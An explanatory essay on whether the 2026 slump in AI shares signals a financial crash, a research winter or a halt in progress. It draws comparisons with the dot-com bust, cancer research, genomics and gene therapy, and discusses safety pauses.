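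WXXI News' *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) gives several causes for the bad week. Higher interest rates had made data centers more expensive to finance. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI. The chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had resigned over his personal conduct. Voters had also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Constantin. None of these was a failure of the technology. Levent Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same Friday.

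Shares partly recovered, but on 1 December Nvidia was still about 34 percent below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026) reports that after another bad day on 4 December, the Nasdaq was up 4.1 percent for the year.

Shares had fallen less sharply a year earlier, amid the same fears of a bubble. The Nasdaq was down 7 percent when Mint's *S&P 500 is on track for its worst November performance since 2008* (2025) appeared, but shares later climbed to new records. The 2026 decline may also prove temporary, but its moderate size doesn't show that it will. The S&P 500, a broader index, lost 11.6 percent between 6 October and 20 November. By the end of 2000, it had lost nearly 15 percent from its peak, according to Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially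 burst, but the major risk remains* (2026), and most of the dot-com crash was still to come.

### A crash, a winter and a halt

People who warn of a "bubble" or a "wall" often confuse three different events: a financial crash, in which the prices of shares and loans collapse; a research winter, in which funding for AI and interest in it stay low for several years; and a halt, in which the best systems stop improving.

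The dot-com bust was a crash, but it did not halt the internet or bring it a general winter. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002. Onwurah, a former engineer at a telecommunications company that went under, recalls that the network builders Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt and that the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lost about 99 percent of their stock value. Yet the number of people online more than doubled between 2000 and 2005, and Google and Amazon became giants. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran, quoted by NDTV Profit, says that only shareholders lost money, because dot-com companies built little. That was true of many websites, but the companies Onwurah describes had borrowed heavily to build networks, and AI companies are more like them.

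An AI crash may leave behind less useful infrastructure than the internet crash did. Optical fiber stays useful for decades, but computers and related equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, who lists obsolescence among the risks to investors. A buyer of a bankrupt data center in 2030 would get a good building and power supply, but the chips would be old.

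A more recent fall in investment did not stop progress either. According to Stanford HAI, corporate investment in AI fell 44 percent, from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period. Total investment is thus a poor guide to progress, at least while the leading developers can still raise money. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to pay for more than 400 training runs at $300 million each, but less than a fifth of its computing commitments. A crash would probably stop the construction of new data centers well before it stopped the training of new models.

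Yoshua Bengio fears the opposite sequence, in which a halt causes a crash. In Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, he calls it a "clear possibility" that developers will meet a difficulty they cannot quickly solve, though he thinks a stall is unlikely. Investors who were counting on steady progress would then have paid too much. In the same article, the analyst Benedict Evans argues that the spending is large but not impossible, and compares it with the $600 billion a year that oil and gas companies spend. The five technology companies' projected spending for 2026 has since passed that figure, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

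In January 2026, Carlo Graziani's *The Coming AI Winter* predicted that the boom would fail because systems that learn from data cannot reason, "even in principle". The mathematical proofs later that year are hard to reconcile with this claim. If a winter comes soon, the most likely cause is that capable systems earn too little to repay their cost. That would make it more like the end of the expert-systems boom than the British winter associated with the Lighthill report.

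### Could governments keep research going?

Governments have strategic reasons to continue funding AI. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the AI100 panel concluded that states increasingly treat the governance of AI as a matter of national security. Fear of Japan similarly revived British funding in the 1980s.

But governments could not easily replace private money on the present scale. Chinese state investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI, less than a quarter of what the five American companies are expected to spend in 2026 alone. Rivalry makes a complete loss of research funding unlikely, at least in the United States and China, but it gives less protection to the plans for enormous data centers. It also did not prevent DARPA's cuts in 1988, which came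 while Japan's Fifth Generation project was still running.

### What happened after medicine's broken promises?

Medicine's record suggests that overpromising is not enough to cause a winter. When Nixon signed the law that began the American "war on cancer" in 1971, some campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. The cure did not come, but the National Cancer Institute's budget grew from about $230 million in 1971 to about $1 billion in 1980. It then stayed flat for several years while high inflation reduced its value. In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the country was losing the war. Their verdict was as damaging as Lighthill's on AI, yet the budget kept growing and is now about $7 billion.

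The Human Genome Project also fell short of what its leaders promised. Prasad, a critic of medical hype, recalls that Francis Collins, who led the project, expected doctors to be choosing blood-pressure pills based on patients' genes by 2015. Genomics shares crashed in the early 2000s and investors lost heavily, but research continued. The column in Mint points out that the boom helped to pay for better sequencing technology. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. The whole agency's budget then stagnated for about a decade, mainly because the planned doubling was complete and Congress had other priorities.

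IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients, sometimes gave unsafe advice. Hospitals lost interest, and IBM sold much of its health-data business in 2022. But investors did not abandon AI because of it. Corporate investment in AI rose from $54 billion in 2017, when Watson's problems were becoming public, to $361 billion in 2021, according to Stanford HAI.

The three cases suggest that a broken promise is much more dangerous to a product than to a field. A hospital could compare Watson's advice with a doctor's and stop paying. Voters kept supporting cancer research because cancer was still killing their relatives and they had nothing better to replace the research with. AI research in 1973 had no such public support. People who now defend AI spending as a way to cure disease may gain some of it, but public health budgets are far too small to fund the present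 boom.

However, these are famous cases, and medicine has had at least one real winter. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators stopped the university's trials, and many investors stayed away from gene therapy for years. The field had also overpromised, but the death was the immediate cause of the winter.

### A slowdown for safety

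AI development could also slow because people consider it dangerous. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has called for a temporary halt, and a serious accident might lead a government to impose one. The recent votes against data centers are a different obstacle, since voters objected mainly to the buildings' energy and water use. Some of those projects will move to states with less opposition, although Martin quotes an analyst who expects the search for new sites to cause delays.

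A voluntary pause in research does not have to lead to a winter. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next year they agreed on safety rules at a meeting in Asilomar, California, and resumed the work, and a biotechnology industry soon followed. Gene therapy fared worse because its slowdown followed a death and made patients and investors lose trust in the field.

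Outsiders could find it hard to tell a safety pause from a winter, because companies release fewer new models in both. A company that had run out of money or ideas could claim to be holding back for safety. Its spending would be a useful clue, since a company that expects to resume has a reason to keep its researchers and computers. Tests of its unreleased models by outside experts would also help.

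The harm to science would depend on the field. If developers stopped training new models for two years, mathematicians might wait about two years longer for some proofs, although existing models would keep finding others. Patients waiting for a drug already in a five-year trial would hardly be affected.
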